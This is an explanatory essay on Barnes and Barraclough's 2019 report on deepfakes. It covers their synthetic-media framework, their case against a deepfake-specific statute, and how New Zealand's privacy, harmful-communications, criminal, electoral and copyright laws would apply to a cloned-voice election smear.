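# Curtis Barnes on whether New Zealand needs deepfake-specific law

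## The 2019 report and the question it asked

*Perception Inception* (2019), by the lawyers Curtis Barnes and Tom Barraclough, examines how New Zealand law applies to deepfakes. These are realistic synthetic video, images or audio, usually made with machine learning, that show a person doing or saying something they did not. Barnes and Barraclough found that many existing laws already touch the likely harms, and they were "not convinced" that substantial new law was necessary or the best response. If a change did prove necessary, they expected it to be a nuanced amendment to existing rules.

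### The authors and the occasion

Barnes and Barraclough were then co-directors of Brainbox, a research company and think tank working on law, policy and emerging technology, founded in 2018 according to Tech Policy Press' profile *Tom Barraclough*. The New Zealand Law Foundation, which funds legal research, contributed NZ$80,250 to the research, according to its notice *Research on deepfakes released* (2019). A University of Otago centre for law and emerging technologies and an Auckland development agency's virtual reality initiative also gave support. Over nine months, Barnes and Barraclough worked through the technical and legal material and talked to people in industry, academia and government, whom they chose not to name. Some of their forecasts about the technology are based on these conversations, so readers cannot fully check them.

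The 136-page report came out on 21 May 2019, days after the Christchurch Call, the pledge on violent extremist content that governments and technology companies made following that year's mosque attacks. In the launch press release, which Scoop carried as *Resist rushing to new “deepfake” law, study finds*, Barraclough predicted that synthetic media would be the next wave of content to worry governments and technology companies. Every quotation in the release is his, but Barnes co-wrote the report, and the two men present its arguments jointly as "we".

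They returned to the subject in *Deepfakes and synthetic media* (2021), a chapter in a Routledge book on emerging technologies and international security. Barnes's other reports, listed by the policy library APO, are about accessibility legislation for disabled people and about publishing court judgments as digital data. His undated contributor page at Lawfare describes him as a director of Brainbox and an editor of the journal *AI and Ethics*, with a master's degree in law from Otago.

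By 2019 deepfakes had already caused harm. From about 2017 people had been posting pornographic videos that used software to put famous actresses' faces on adult performers' bodies, and websites devoted to such videos followed. Scarlett Johansson, a frequent target, tried to get them removed and eventually gave up. Barnes and Barraclough also describe "Maisy Kinsley", a supposed Bloomberg journalist with a computer-generated photograph and 195 LinkedIn connections. Her Twitter account followed investors who were betting against Tesla's shares, and at least one of them reported that whoever ran it had tried to get personal information from him.

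Their third case, from Gabon, was stranger because nobody could establish that anything was fake. President Ali Bongo had been abroad for months for medical treatment when an official video of him appeared. He barely blinked and his speech was unusual, and political opponents called the video a fabrication. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, was suspicious of it but could not determine whether it was authentic. The video became one of several factors that led to an attempted military coup. Barnes and Barraclough concluded that the existence of deepfake technology had created the doubt, whether or not anyone had used it.

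New Zealand had seen little of this, which the authors treated as a chance to prepare. Clumsy rules could also hurt the country, because they might cover the work of Weta Digital, the film effects company, and Soul Machines, which makes animated "digital humans".

A convincing fake still took some skill in 2019. Barnes and Barraclough estimated that a skilled person with a consumer-level computer could produce a relatively realistic fake of the prime minister from five to ten minutes of video, or twenty to thirty minutes of audio. Minh Nguyen, a lecturer at Auckland University of Technology, agreed in the Science Media Centre's *Deepfake and the law* that making realistic video was "not easy for most people", though he thought voices were easier. Fakes have since become much easier to make. By 2025 AI tools for images and voices were in wide use, and small teams could quickly produce professional-grade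 material, according to Digital Watch's *The rise and risks of synthetic media*. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an experiment in which people could no longer reliably tell the output of publicly available tools from authentic images, audio and video. Barnes and Barraclough had thought it likely that within five years most internet users would regularly consume realistic media with no relationship to reality.

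### Why "synthetic media"

The word "deepfake" first referred to video and audio synthesised from existing recordings using deep learning, a branch of machine learning, but people came to use it more broadly. Barnes and Barraclough point to a *New Zealand Listener* special issue titled "Deep Fake" that barely mentioned the technology and dealt with fake news in general, and to the press habit of calling an OpenAI text generator "deepfakes for text". They thought the word's meaning was too unstable to safely base a legal rule on, which is one of their reasons for advising against a deepfake statute.

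The authors use a much wider term, "synthetic media", for digital images, video and sound that computers have constructed or altered to some degree. This includes deepfakes, but also ordinary phone photographs. A phone converts light into data, filters out noise, may correct red eyes, and on some models combines what several cameras have recorded. When the authors gave evidence on synthetic media and political deception to a parliamentary committee by video link, they noticed that the conferencing software had a built-in feature for touching up the speaker's face.

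Their favourite example is the first picture of a black hole, released in April 2019. Eight telescopes around the world collected radio waves, which the human eye can't detect, and supercomputers combined the data into an image. Few pictures have been processed more heavily, yet this one is reliable enough for scientists to use in their research, which shows that manipulation alone does not make an image false.

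The category is so broad that it includes both a holiday snap and a fabricated sex video, so it doesn't help legislators decide what to restrict. They have to rely on the rest of the framework for that.

### Three categories and three conditions

Barnes and Barraclough built a vocabulary for describing new cases as they arise. They decided against organising their analysis around hypothetical cases because they could often think of an equally plausible low-tech way to achieve the same end as a scheme that used synthetic media. New tools were also appearing almost daily, so the answer to one scenario might be of little use for the next.

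Anyone using it should usually start by asking what harm they want to avoid or remedy. Harm can come from an item's creation, content or dissemination, and different laws deal with each. Three categories of technology come next.

Capture technologies (category 1) detect light or sound and convert it into digital data, as the microphones in noise-cancelling headphones do with the noise around the wearer. Manipulation technologies (category 2) alter digital data or generate data that give the impression of a recording. Music software such as Ableton Live belongs here because it can produce what sounds like a recording of a performance that never took place. Display technologies (category 3) turn data back into light or sound that people can see or hear, as a hologram does. This category also includes the digital files themselves, provided that something can display them.

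The categories overlap, and a smartphone contains all three. The authors admit that the line between capture and manipulation is hard to draw in practice, since a digital camera manipulates data while capturing it. They keep the line because it shows how a deepfake differs from a video shot on a camera. Someone who makes a deepfake works only with files, often ones that other people recorded for other purposes, and need never point a camera at the victim. A law about how people make recordings may therefore cover little of what that person does, while a law about handling data, or about what an image shows, may cover much more.

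The three conditions describe how people deal with what the technologies produce. The first is the appearance of veridicality, meaning the extent to which an item seems to be a reliable representation of something that happened. The report's test is whether a reasonable observer would believe that a camera or microphone had recorded the item. An item that passes implies that it was recorded and that what the viewer sees corresponds closely to what was there, which hides the part that manipulation played.

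For Barnes and Barraclough, reliability always means reliability for some purpose. Their best example is the parking display in a newer car, which shows the vehicle from above as though a camera were hovering over the roof. Software assembles this view from several cameras around the bodywork, and the driver may never realise it. The display is deceptive in one sense, but drivers rely on it to avoid hitting things, and it is accurate enough for that.

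Multiplicity, the second condition, is the possibility that several people contributed to making and spreading an item. For example, one person posts a harmless digital photograph. A second edits it and reposts it in another context, and the edited version ends up in a set of training data. A third uses that data to make a deepfake video, which a fourth uses to deceive. A court would have to work out who is responsible and to what degree. The same problem arises with a synthesised voice if its maker trained the software on recordings that someone else had collected in a different context.

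The third condition, dissemination, separates the existence of an item from the act of sharing it. In the authors' view, a computer-generated photograph of a person who does not exist harms nobody until someone circulates it deceptively. A deepfake that a researcher makes with the subject's consent may be harmless, then become very harmful when another person releases it without the context. The authors think many objections to synthetic media are really objections to its distribution, but they allow that creation can itself be a harm, for instance when it intrudes on someone's privacy.

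Barnes and Barraclough applied the scheme to well over a dozen technologies. Several of them rely heavily on manipulation and still differ greatly in their power to mislead:

| Item | Categories mainly involved | Capacity to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Animated film | Manipulation | Little: viewers can tell that no camera recorded the scene |
| Virtual reality | Manipulation and display | Low: wearing a headset makes the artifice obvious |
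| Computer-generated face | Manipulation | Significant: it looks like an ordinary photograph |
| Synthesised voice | Generally all three | High: it sounds as if a microphone is relaying a real speaker |
| Deepfake video | Manipulation of existing material | High: it looks like a recording and hides the alteration |

Under the framework, policymakers would ask how far someone has manipulated an item, and whether the manipulation makes it more or less reliable as a record of actual events. A rule that sorted media into real and fake would group the deepfake with the animated film, the black hole image and most phone photographs. The effect on reliability depends on context, including what the person presenting the item claimed about it and what the viewer was using it for. The framework does not settle how much unreliability the law should tolerate, so the report uses the tests in existing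 statutes for that.

### What the authors asked of the law

The last part of the study applies the framework to those statutes, along with court decisions and industry codes. According to the press release, at least 16 acts and formal guidelines touch on the potential harms. Barnes and Barraclough set out to show only that each body of law *could* apply to synthetic media. They pointed out obvious gaps but did not judge whether the law was adequate, because they considered the possible facts too varied. Their research mainly supports the claim that existing law applies, which is weaker than the claim that it is enough. Their advice to wait rests on further arguments about free expression and the difficulty of enforcing any law in this field, old or new.

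The authors wanted existing legislation to be tried before Parliament passed anything substantial. They wanted the agencies that administer it to agree on who is responsible for what and to tell the public. They also recommended that those agencies consider their access to digital forensic services, because many cases will depend on expert evidence, and that anyone releasing highly realistic synthetic media consider labelling it to show how far it was manipulated. They opposed a new property right in a person's face or voice and preferred to protect people through privacy law. Their requests for legislation were smaller. They wanted the review of the Copyright Act to take account of multiplicity and manipulation tools, and Parliament to clarify whether section 216G of the Crimes Act, on intimate visual recordings, is mainly about capture or manipulation.

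The 2019 report proposed that the Privacy Commissioner ask the public how far people can reasonably expect that nobody will create synthetic media about them without their consent. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *OPC Submission on Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026), the Commissioner supported the bill, which deals with sexual deepfakes, and added that the broader issues arising from synthetic media still needed further policy work. The Commissioner warned that failing to address them may contribute to significant privacy harms in New Zealand.

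## Why Barnes and Barraclough advised against a deepfake statute

Barnes and Barraclough gave four main reasons for caution. Legislators would struggle to define what they were banning, a ban would restrict free expression, a new law would be as hard to enforce as existing ones, and politicians acting in alarm might draft it badly. These reasons make a strong case against a general ban on fake or manipulated media, but a much weaker one against an offence that covers one specific harm.

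### Defining what to ban

Barnes and Barraclough thought that neither "manipulated" nor "fake" was a workable basis for a legal ban. A ban on manipulated media would cover almost everything digital, including phone photographs. Whether a video is fake depends on its context, which a court can usually work out only afterwards. They thought the main risk was that lawmakers would treat manipulation as proof of falsity. A ban might then cover harmless material, or officials might enforce it only against material that offended the prevailing orthodoxy.

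The word "deepfake" had no settled meaning either. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the American law professors Chesney and Citron trace the label to pornographic face-swaps but use it for all "hyper-realistic digital falsification of images, video, and audio".

Barnes and Barraclough discuss overseas drafts including the *Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act of 2018*, a bill that Senator Ben Sasse introduced in the US Congress. The bill's definition covers an audiovisual record that "would falsely appear to a reasonable observer to be an authentic record" of what a person said or did. This is close to Barnes and Barraclough's own test for whether an item looks real.

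How the definition applies depends on context, as Barnes and Barraclough warned, and it can cover satire. In 2018 BuzzFeed released a public service announcement about disinformation in which a synthetic Barack Obama says things he never said. Partway through, the comedian Jordan Peele appears on screen, supplying the voice. A reasonable observer who watches that far knows the video is fake, so it would probably fall outside the definition. If someone reposts only the opening, that clip falls inside it, and so does a deadpan satire with no such reveal.

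However, the definition was only part of the offence. The bill would have punished people who made or distributed a deepfake intending to facilitate a crime or a civil wrong, and it exempted anything that the First Amendment protects. These limits would have protected most satirists. Barnes and Barraclough quoted the definition without them, which makes the bill look broader than it was. The limits also made the bill less useful, because it mostly added a penalty to conduct that was already unlawful. The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB3805* (2018).

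A ban limited to one kind of harm avoids most of the definition problem. ALEC, an American group that drafts model bills for state legislatures, reused the "reasonable observer" wording in its *Stop Non-Consensual Distribution of Intimate Deepfake Media Act*. The model act targets pornographic media that shows an identifiable person's face on someone else's body and is distributed without permission and with intent to cause harm. The definition can be loose because these other conditions exclude harmless cases such as the Obama video, animated films and phone photographs.

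Barnes and Barraclough's account of the risks also supports their advice against a deepfake statute. They distinguished harm to identifiable people from harm to groups, to civic life and to general values such as trust in recordings, and observed that the risks become more ambiguous the further they are from an identifiable victim. A law is easier to draft if it starts with identifiable victims. New Zealand's 2025 bill on sexual deepfakes does this through the existing term "intimate visual recording". Netsafe (2026), the country's online safety organisation, supported this approach and proposed one change.

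### Free expression

The New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990 protects video, images and sound as forms of expression. Any limit on them must be one the state can justify in a free and democratic society. The courts cannot strike down a statute that fails this test, so in practice the argument is addressed to Parliament.

Lying is not generally unlawful in New Zealand. The law intervenes in particular settings, such as perjury, fraud and misleading advertising, where a falsehood does a recognised kind of damage. A general ban on false video would be a major departure because it would forbid people to show on screen what they could lawfully say in print. Parliament could still prohibit falsehoods in another specific setting, as long as it can justify the limit.

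Barnes and Barraclough also suggested that legislators may have left some gaps in existing law intentionally, to protect civil and human rights. That may be true of some gaps, but each case needs evidence, because legislators who wrote an offence before deepfakes existed may not have thought of them.

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill is the clearest example of what worried them. It let the government order content taken down and make publishers display corrections stating what it considered the facts. Human Rights Watch urged Singapore to reject the bill as "sweeping", but Parliament passed it in May 2019, shortly before *Perception Inception* came out. The bill is good evidence of the danger of letting ministers rule on truth, but weak evidence about deepfake laws in particular, because it covered false statements of every kind, including text.

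Singapore later took a narrower approach to synthetic media. In 2024 its parliament passed a bill that, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, bans digitally made or altered content during elections if it realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not. In March 2026 the government of New South Wales introduced a ban on publishing deepfakes during an election period. According to NSW Parliament's *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW*, South Australia, many American states and one Canadian province also have laws on political deepfakes. Members of the New South Wales parliament debated whether the new offences were consistent with the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Even a narrowly drafted law is open to the free speech objection when it restricts political speech. The objection is much weaker against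 a ban on sexual images of identifiable people, which contribute little to public debate.

New York legislators tried a third approach. Their bill would have made a person's "persona" their personal property, which they could sell or leave to their heirs, and restricted the use of digital replicas in expressive works. Disney, NBCUniversal and the Motion Picture Association of America opposed it. Barnes and Barraclough cite this opposition as evidence of overreach, but studios profit from making digital replicas, so they had an interest in the outcome. The bill passed the state Assembly in 2018 but failed in the Senate. In 2020 New York enacted a narrower law that protects dead performers against some digital replicas and lets living people sue over sexual deepfakes.

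Replica rights are also hard to define. Victoria University of Wellington's *Deepfakes can ruin lives and livelihoods* (2025) examines a later American proposal, the No Fakes Bill, which covers replicas that are "readily identifiable" as a particular individual. Famous actors would qualify, but it is unclear whether the bill would protect someone recognisable only to family, friends and workmates.

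### Enforcement

Suppose someone posts a damaging deepfake from an anonymous account on a foreign platform. The victim has to find out who made it, and may need help from a company that has no office in New Zealand. Proving that the video is fake may take a forensic expert, and there are few of them anywhere. The legal costs may far exceed any compensation, and the video can spread worldwide long before a hearing.

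Barnes and Barraclough expected a new statute to meet the same obstacles. They thought it could make matters worse by further burdening already stretched services and creating barriers for new companies. They also thought platforms' terms of use were often a more effective remedy than domestic law. In a press release carried by Scoop, Barraclough said enforcing existing law would be "difficult enough".

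Later accounts support Barnes and Barraclough on the obstacles to enforcement. In Clement (2024), *Legislative gap leaves New Zealand exposed to deepfakes*, the University of Auckland law professor Alex Sims says that even the best law will fail without other enforcement measures. ITAS's *Deepfakes*, which describes a German research project, adds that perpetrators often remain anonymous and that many victims never report the abuse.

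But better forensic services would not close a gap in the law, because the police cannot charge someone whose conduct no offence covers, even if that person confesses. Sims called New Zealand's law "woefully behind" as well as hard to enforce, and the German project found existing rules often too vague to support prosecutions. Victoria University of Wellington's *Sexualised deepfakes on X are a sign of things to come* (2026) describes legal protection in New Zealand as even less certain when an image is entirely synthetic. The difficulty of enforcement is a reason to pay for investigators and expect less from a new offence, but not a good reason to leave harmful conduct lawful.

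New law can also remove some of the obstacles. Barnes and Barraclough point out that many existing rules apply without proof that a recording is fake, for instance because the content is objectionable either way. A new offence for sexual images could work the same way. If it treated genuine and synthetic images alike, prosecutors would not have to prove which kind they had and would need fewer forensic experts. Anonymity, cost and foreign platforms would still be obstacles.

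### Urgency

Barnes and Barraclough distrusted claims that deepfakes had created a crisis. People had been making deceptive images and recordings for generations, and old methods still worked. In one recent case, three conmen used make-up and a replica of the French foreign minister's office to impersonate him and obtain more than €8 million. Barnes and Barraclough quote Chesney and Citron's remark that "harmful lies are nothing new", although Chesney and Citron were far more alarmed and had called deepfakes "a looming crisis".

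Barnes and Barraclough accepted that synthetic media had become easier and cheaper to make, more realistic, and able to show things that were previously very hard to fake. But they complained that politicians often use a new technology to justify limits on rights, and that these limits are then difficult to undo.

Barnes and Barraclough wrote their report when there was pressure to legislate. A week before it came out, the Helen Clark Foundation's *Anti-social media* recommended a "legislative response" to terrorist and harmful content online, arguing that social media companies profit from offensive posts that attract attention. Australia had passed a law on "abhorrent violent material" less than three weeks after the Christchurch attacks, with prison terms for people who ran hosting services and failed to remove it. Barnes and Barraclough listed this law among the overseas measures that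 critics had attacked, mostly for broad or ambiguous language. Only some of those measures dealt specifically with synthetic media, so they are better evidence about hasty internet law in general than about deepfake statutes.

The experts who responded to the report in May 2019 mostly welcomed this caution. Amy Fletcher, a political scientist at the University of Canterbury, told the Science Media Centre that Barnes and Barraclough were right to warn against "knee-jerk regulatory responses". But she worried about deepfakes in elections because societies had not yet learned to manage the downsides of Twitter and Facebook.

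Donald Matheson, who studies media at the same university, agreed that legislators should not write a new law for "each new twist of digital technology", and he was wary of giving censors or police more power. He wanted news organisations and social media platforms to mark files when alterations affected their claims about reality. If the government was going to regulate, he preferred measures that made it harder for misinformation to take hold by strengthening journalism and other public interest sources of information. Minh Nguyen, the computing lecturer, explained the technology and warned of phone scams using synthetic voices, but did not comment on whether the law should change.

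Neither Fletcher nor Matheson is a lawyer, and neither examined whether the existing statutes would work. Their comments support Barnes and Barraclough's political judgement more than their legal judgement.

The urgency argument is mainly about timing. It supports drafting slowly and consulting widely, but it weakens as years pass and real cases accumulate. It also rests on the premise that deception is the main problem, which is not true of every harm. A sexual deepfake can humiliate its subject even if every viewer knows it is fake.

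### How far the advice went

Barnes and Barraclough left open the possibility that New Zealand would need new law, writing in the introduction, "We do not rule this out". Their advice to rely on existing legislation applied only "for now". They wanted any new legislation to involve broad public consultation and careful attention to both privacy and free expression.

In the meantime, the agencies had work to do that did not need an act of Parliament. They were supposed to publish who was responsible for what, so that companies would know which uses of the technology were lawful, and victims and their lawyers would know which remedies to try. They were also supposed to warn the public about synthetic media without making people distrust every recording they saw.

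The advice to wait has a problem. Barnes and Barraclough expected flaws in existing law to emerge partly through individual cases, but they also expected cost and delay to keep many victims out of court. If few people sue or complain, few flaws will emerge, and the lack of cases could look like evidence that the law is working. Victims who do come forward have to test uncertain law at their own expense.

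### Later statements by Barnes and Brainbox

Barnes returned to online regulation in 2022, this time writing about social media platforms in general. New Zealand had just adopted a voluntary, industry-led code of practice on online safety. In *Platforms Are Testing Self-Regulation in New Zealand*, Barnes, Barraclough and Robins (2022) judged that structural weaknesses would probably make the code ineffective in promoting "true transparency and accountability". So Barnes's caution about new statutes did not amount to confidence in self-regulation.

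Brainbox became more supportive of a regulator over time. In 2019 Barraclough had asked people calling for a social media regulator to explain what standards it would apply and whether existing agencies could do the job better. In June 2023 the Department of Internal Affairs proposed an independent regulator to oversee codes of practice for both social and traditional media. Barraclough called this approach "the right way to go" in a statement that Scoop published as *DIA Media Regulation Overhaul Shows Promise, But Deserves Rigorous Public Scrutiny*. He supported it partly because it did not expand the categories of illegal content. He objected to grouping traditional media with social media, and found it strange that the plan left out the Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015, New Zealand's main statute on harm caused by online messages and posts.

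The government dropped the plan in 2024. In *Navigating the Boundaries of Digital Platform Content Regulation in New Zealand*, Howell and Potgieter (2025) count it as the third failed attempt to legislate on hate speech and online content moderation. They also note that people disagree about what harm the same content does, which makes it hard to define what a regulator should restrict.

In slides for a March 2024 seminar, Barraclough doubted that New Zealand would pass a general AI act, because the task was difficult, the country had limited influence and companies might leave the market. "If we do legislate it will be targeted", he wrote, giving crimes using synthetic media as an example. This was a prediction, not a recommendation, but it fits the "nuanced amendment" that he and Barnes had expected five years earlier.

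## What existing New Zealand law reaches, and where it stops

Barnes and Barraclough were largely right, except about sexual images, that existing law covers many harmful uses of synthetic media. The law is strongest on fraud and blackmail. It is much weaker on political fakes, which electoral law prohibits only for a few days, and on copies of a face or voice that deceive nobody.

A hypothetical case helps to compare the statutes. Two days before polling day in New Zealand's 2026 general election, an anonymous account posts an audio clip in which a candidate seems to promise a property developer a favour in return for a donation. She never said it. Someone used software to clone her voice from recordings of her speeches.

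The main statutes have different requirements:

| Law | What someone must show | Who can act | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDCA, civil route | A serious or repeated breach of a communication principle, causing or likely to cause serious emotional distress | Mainly the person affected, after complaining to Netsafe | District Court orders, such as removal or a correction |
| Privacy Act 2020 | A breach of a privacy principle and, usually, resulting harm | Mainly the person affected, through the Privacy Commissioner | A settlement, a compliance notice or damages |
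| Crimes Act, deception | Intent to deceive, plus a benefit obtained or a loss caused | Police | Up to seven years in prison |
| Crimes Act, blackmail | A threat to accuse or disclose, made to force compliance and to gain a benefit or cause loss | Police | Prison |
| Electoral Act, section 199A | A statement the publisher knows is false, published just before or on polling day to influence a vote | Police, usually after a referral from the Electoral Commission | Conviction for a "corrupt practice" |
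| Copyright Act | Copying of a substantial part of a protected work without permission | The copyright owner | Damages, an injunction or removal by a platform |

### Harmful digital communications

The candidate would probably start with the HDCA. Its ten communication principles include rules against threats, grossly offensive messages and false allegations. She must complain to Netsafe before going to court. Netsafe can negotiate with the person who posted the clip or with the platform, but it can't force either to act.

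The Act easily covers fabricated material, because posting information about a victim counts "whether truthful or untruthful". Barnes and Barraclough argued that a realistic video could be a false allegation even without a caption. In their example, a synthetic video shows a "Mr Doe" committing a robbery, and any reasonable viewer would take it as evidence against him. They thought merely claiming to have such a video could breach the Act if the claim caused enough distress. But the Act does not apply to someone who makes a fake and keeps it private, because they have not communicated anything.

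The District Court can order a person to remove material, publish a correction or apologise. It can also order a website's host to identify an anonymous poster to the court, which the candidate would need. Defying an order is a criminal offence. But she is unlikely to complete Netsafe's process and a court hearing in two days, and Barnes and Barraclough doubted that a later apology would reach as many people as the original video.

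She also has to show serious emotional distress. A politician who is angry but coping may not qualify, and harm to voters who believed the clip does not count under the Act. The court must also respect the Bill of Rights Act, so a judge would be careful about suppressing a political recording before anyone had shown it was fake.

Later guidance supports the 2019 reading of the Act. Melnitzer (2026), in *Personality Rights Protection*, quotes Netsafe guidelines under which the HDCA covers AI-generated or modified images that cause, or are likely to cause, harm. But Thomas Huthwaite, an intellectual property lawyer Melnitzer interviewed, said the Act had not yet been well tested on misuse of a person's likeness. Clement reports that the civil route usually leads, at best, to an apology and removal of the content.

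### Privacy

Barnes and Barraclough thought privacy law was the natural way to deal with most deepfakes of real people. They analysed the Privacy Act 1993, which the Privacy Act 2020 replaced in December 2020. They had seen the bill for the new Act and expected their conclusions to hold under it. The new Act still defines personal information as information about an identifiable individual, the definition central to their analysis.

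Barnes and Barraclough proposed reading the Act's definition of personal information as covering information that purports to be about someone. On that reading, the candidate's clip would be information about her even though the conversation never happened. The Act lets people ask an organisation to correct what it holds about them, and it requires organisations to take reasonable steps to check accuracy before using information. Barnes and Barraclough pointed out that these rules would hardly work if wrong information fell outside the Act.

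The law firm Chapman Tripp, however, warned in early 2024 that the Act might not help victims of deepfakes, because some court decisions had indicated that only disclosing true facts invades privacy. Barnes and Barraclough have the better argument about the Act, because its text includes the right to correction. The firm's doubt is more serious for the separate right to sue for breach of privacy, which judges developed around the publication of private facts.

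It is harder to say which privacy principle the maker of a deepfake breaks. Several principles govern the collection of information, and Barnes and Barraclough suggested that "collect" could include "create". They relied on a 2014 tribunal decision that read "collect" broadly in a surveillance case, but admitted that their reading made the wording awkward. The 2020 Act makes that reading harder to defend, because it defines collecting as taking steps to seek or obtain information. This definition fits gathering samples of the candidate's voice better than generating a new sentence from them.

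The disclosure principle suits her case better. It exempts information from publicly available publications, unless disclosing it would be unfair or unreasonable. Her speeches are public, but the clip is a new recording that nobody had published before. Barnes and Barraclough distinguished in this way a person's face or voice, which anyone may see or hear, from a fabricated record of what the person did.

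The Act also exempts individuals who handle information for their own personal or domestic affairs. Parliament limited this exemption in 2015, so it no longer protects conduct that an ordinary reasonable person would find highly offensive. The candidate would still have to show harm, such as significant humiliation or damage to her interests. The Privacy Commissioner could question witnesses under oath about how they made a file, and the Human Rights Review Tribunal could later award damages. But the candidate would have no general right to have the clip erased. Barnes and Barraclough called the lack of such a right a significant gap, and the 2020 Act did not add one.

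Recent changes mostly affect organisations. The 2020 Act allows the Commissioner to issue compliance notices and covers overseas companies that do business in New Zealand. In 2025 the Commissioner issued a code on biometric information, which can include data about faces and voices. Since 1 May 2026, organisations that collect personal information indirectly have had to tell the person concerned, with some exceptions. Huthwaite told Melnitzer that this could affect AI developers who scrape the internet for data. The requirement is unlikely to deter someone who clones a candidate's voice at home under a false name.

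### Fraud and blackmail

The Crimes Act deals well with synthetic media used to steal or extort. Obtaining by deception is an offence whatever technology is used. It requires a false representation that the person knows is false or is reckless about, an intention to deceive, and a resulting benefit or loss.

Clement describes a Hong Kong employee who transferred NZ$42 million to scammers after a video call on which everyone else was fake, including the supposed finance chief. In New Zealand, the scammers' conduct would plainly be deception, and the hard part would be catching them.

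Barnes and Barraclough also pointed to the offence of altering or reproducing a document in order to obtain something by deception or cause loss, which is close to forgery. A digital file counts as a document, and the maximum sentence is ten years. The crime is complete once someone makes the alteration with that intent, even if nobody is fooled. The offence fits a doctored invoice or an edited recording. It is less clear that it covers a voice clip generated from scratch, because the clip may neither alter nor reproduce an existing document.

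Prosecutors in a blackmail case do not have to prove whether the threatened disclosure is true or false. The police would have a strong case if the person who made the candidate's clip had demanded money to keep it private, but this person posted it without demanding anything. A prosecutor relying on the deception offences would have to argue that losing votes is a "loss", or that a rival's victory is a "benefit" that the poster obtained. Parliament wrote these offences mainly for fraud, and they do not fit an election lie well.

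### Elections

Section 199A of the Electoral Act makes it an offence to publish a statement with the intention of influencing a vote, knowing that it is false in a material particular. "Statement" includes pictures, gestures and other ways of conveying meaning, so Barnes and Barraclough were almost certain that the section covered deepfake video and synthetic audio.

The offence applies only from two days before polling day until the polls close. Polling day was 7 November, according to News Wire's *National complains about Split Your Vote website* (2026), so the period began on Thursday 5 November. The candidate's clip appeared that day, so it is covered. If it had gone up on Wednesday and stayed online, the person who posted it would have committed an offence under this section only if they promoted or republished it once the period began.

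The short period was deliberate. In a 2016 case, *Peters v The Electoral Commission*, the High Court concluded that Parliament wanted to stop lies that came too late for anyone to answer, without discouraging legitimate campaigning. Richard Worth, a National MP, had told Parliament in 2001 that two days was nowhere near enough time to correct a damaging falsehood. Barnes and Barraclough thought the period deserved another look but were not convinced that deepfakes justified extending it. Proving a fake could take weeks, and some fakes might never be exposed, so they suggested basing any new period on how long voters take to move on from a story. They also mentioned the growth of advance voting, which is a stronger objection to the present rule because early voters may cast their ballots before the offence applies.

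People who share a fake they believe is real are not guilty, because the offence requires them to know it is false. Barnes and Barraclough considered extending the offence to reckless sharing. They thought this would be unfair in 2019, when many people had never heard of deepfakes, but expected it to become fairer as awareness grew. By 2026 ignorance of deepfakes was a much weaker excuse, but the extension could still discourage people from sharing genuine political recordings.

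Section 197 separately prohibits publishing statements on polling day, true or false, that are intended or likely to influence how someone votes. The maximum fine is NZ$20,000. Neither offence gives the candidate a quick way to have the clip removed, and any conviction would come after the result.

Barnes and Barraclough concluded that existing law worked relatively well in these narrow circumstances and relatively poorly outside them. Chapman Tripp called political deepfakes "largely unregulated". Its examples included a faked 2021 video of Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister, smoking crack. There was no general election that year, so the election offences did not apply. The 2025 bill would not change this, because it deals with intimate images.

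Barnes and Barraclough nevertheless doubted that a new electoral law would help. They also considered letting the Chief Censor, who classifies films and other publications, ban deceptive material, but rejected the idea because the office could be overwhelmed, would need forensic services and might become a politicised judge of truth.

Some of the fabrications in the 2026 campaign were much simpler than a deepfake. In August, Elmas's *Disinformation operation targets Chris Hipkins ahead of election* described a foreign-run Facebook page that was inventing stories about the opposition leader every day, including that he had died, was releasing a Netflix special and was suing the broadcaster TVNZ. In October, people shared a fake Labour poster promising to make Ardern governor-general, according to Atkinson's *No, Labour hasn't promised to make Jacinda Ardern NZ governor-general*.

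These cases support Barnes and Barraclough's view that synthetic media is only one way to spread disinformation. A ban on political deepfakes would not have covered a made-up news story. But both fabrications appeared weeks before section 199A applied, which shows how little the law does about political lies for most of a campaign, whatever technology people use.

### Copyright and other regimes

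The copyright in a recording often belongs to someone other than the person in it. If a television company filmed the candidate's speeches, the company could object to someone copying the footage, but she could not. If her own campaign owned the recordings, it could ask the platform to remove the clip. Barnes and Barraclough noted that copyright takedown claims might sometimes be more useful than an order under the HDCA.

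However, the owner must show that someone copied a substantial part of the work. A deepfake video often reuses existing footage, but a cloned voice may contain no part of the recordings used to train the software, even if the training involved copying them. Copyright can also remove too much. As Victoria University of Wellington noted in 2025, New Zealand's copyright law has no exception for parody and satire, so an owner might use it against a harmless joke.

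The candidate could sue for defamation, since the clip falsely accuses her of corruption, but she would need to identify a defendant and pay for the case. The Fair Trading Act covers misleading conduct in trade. Chapman Tripp gives the example of AI-generated videos in which the newsreader Wendy Petrie seemed to promote a gambling scheme. The Act is little use against a political smear unconnected to trade. Broadcasting standards on accuracy and fairness would apply to a radio or television station that played the clip, but not to the original post.

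### Privacy or property

None of these laws gives people a general right to control the use of their face or voice. In *Hosking v Runting* (2004), a case about photographs of a couple's young twins in an Auckland street, the Court of Appeal recognised a right to sue for breach of privacy but found no separate right to sue over the unauthorised use of one's image.

Barnes and Barraclough did not want Parliament to create a property right in a person's likeness. They thought privacy and fair trading law already protected the interests at stake, and that Parliament should fill any gaps by extending privacy statutes. A property right would need a boundary around each person's likeness, and they saw no simple way to draw one. The right could also conflict with copyright, since a film company might own a recording while the actor owned the face in it.

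They were also concerned about what people might sign away. Privacy is a human right, and a New Zealand tribunal had held that organisations cannot use a contract to escape the Privacy Act. An actor who licensed a digital double would therefore keep some control over it. Barnes and Barraclough acknowledged that this control was incomplete, because the Act offered no obvious way to withdraw a broad consent. They also accepted one advantage of property, which is that people can leave it to their heirs.

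In a 2025 article from Victoria University of Wellington, law professors Graeme Austin and Jane Ginsburg argued that an intellectual property right could usefully add to other laws. Their model was the American No Fakes Bill, which would let ordinary people as well as celebrities seek damages and injunctions over unlicensed replicas. The bill would protect good-faith satire and commentary, and limit licences granted by living people to ten years.

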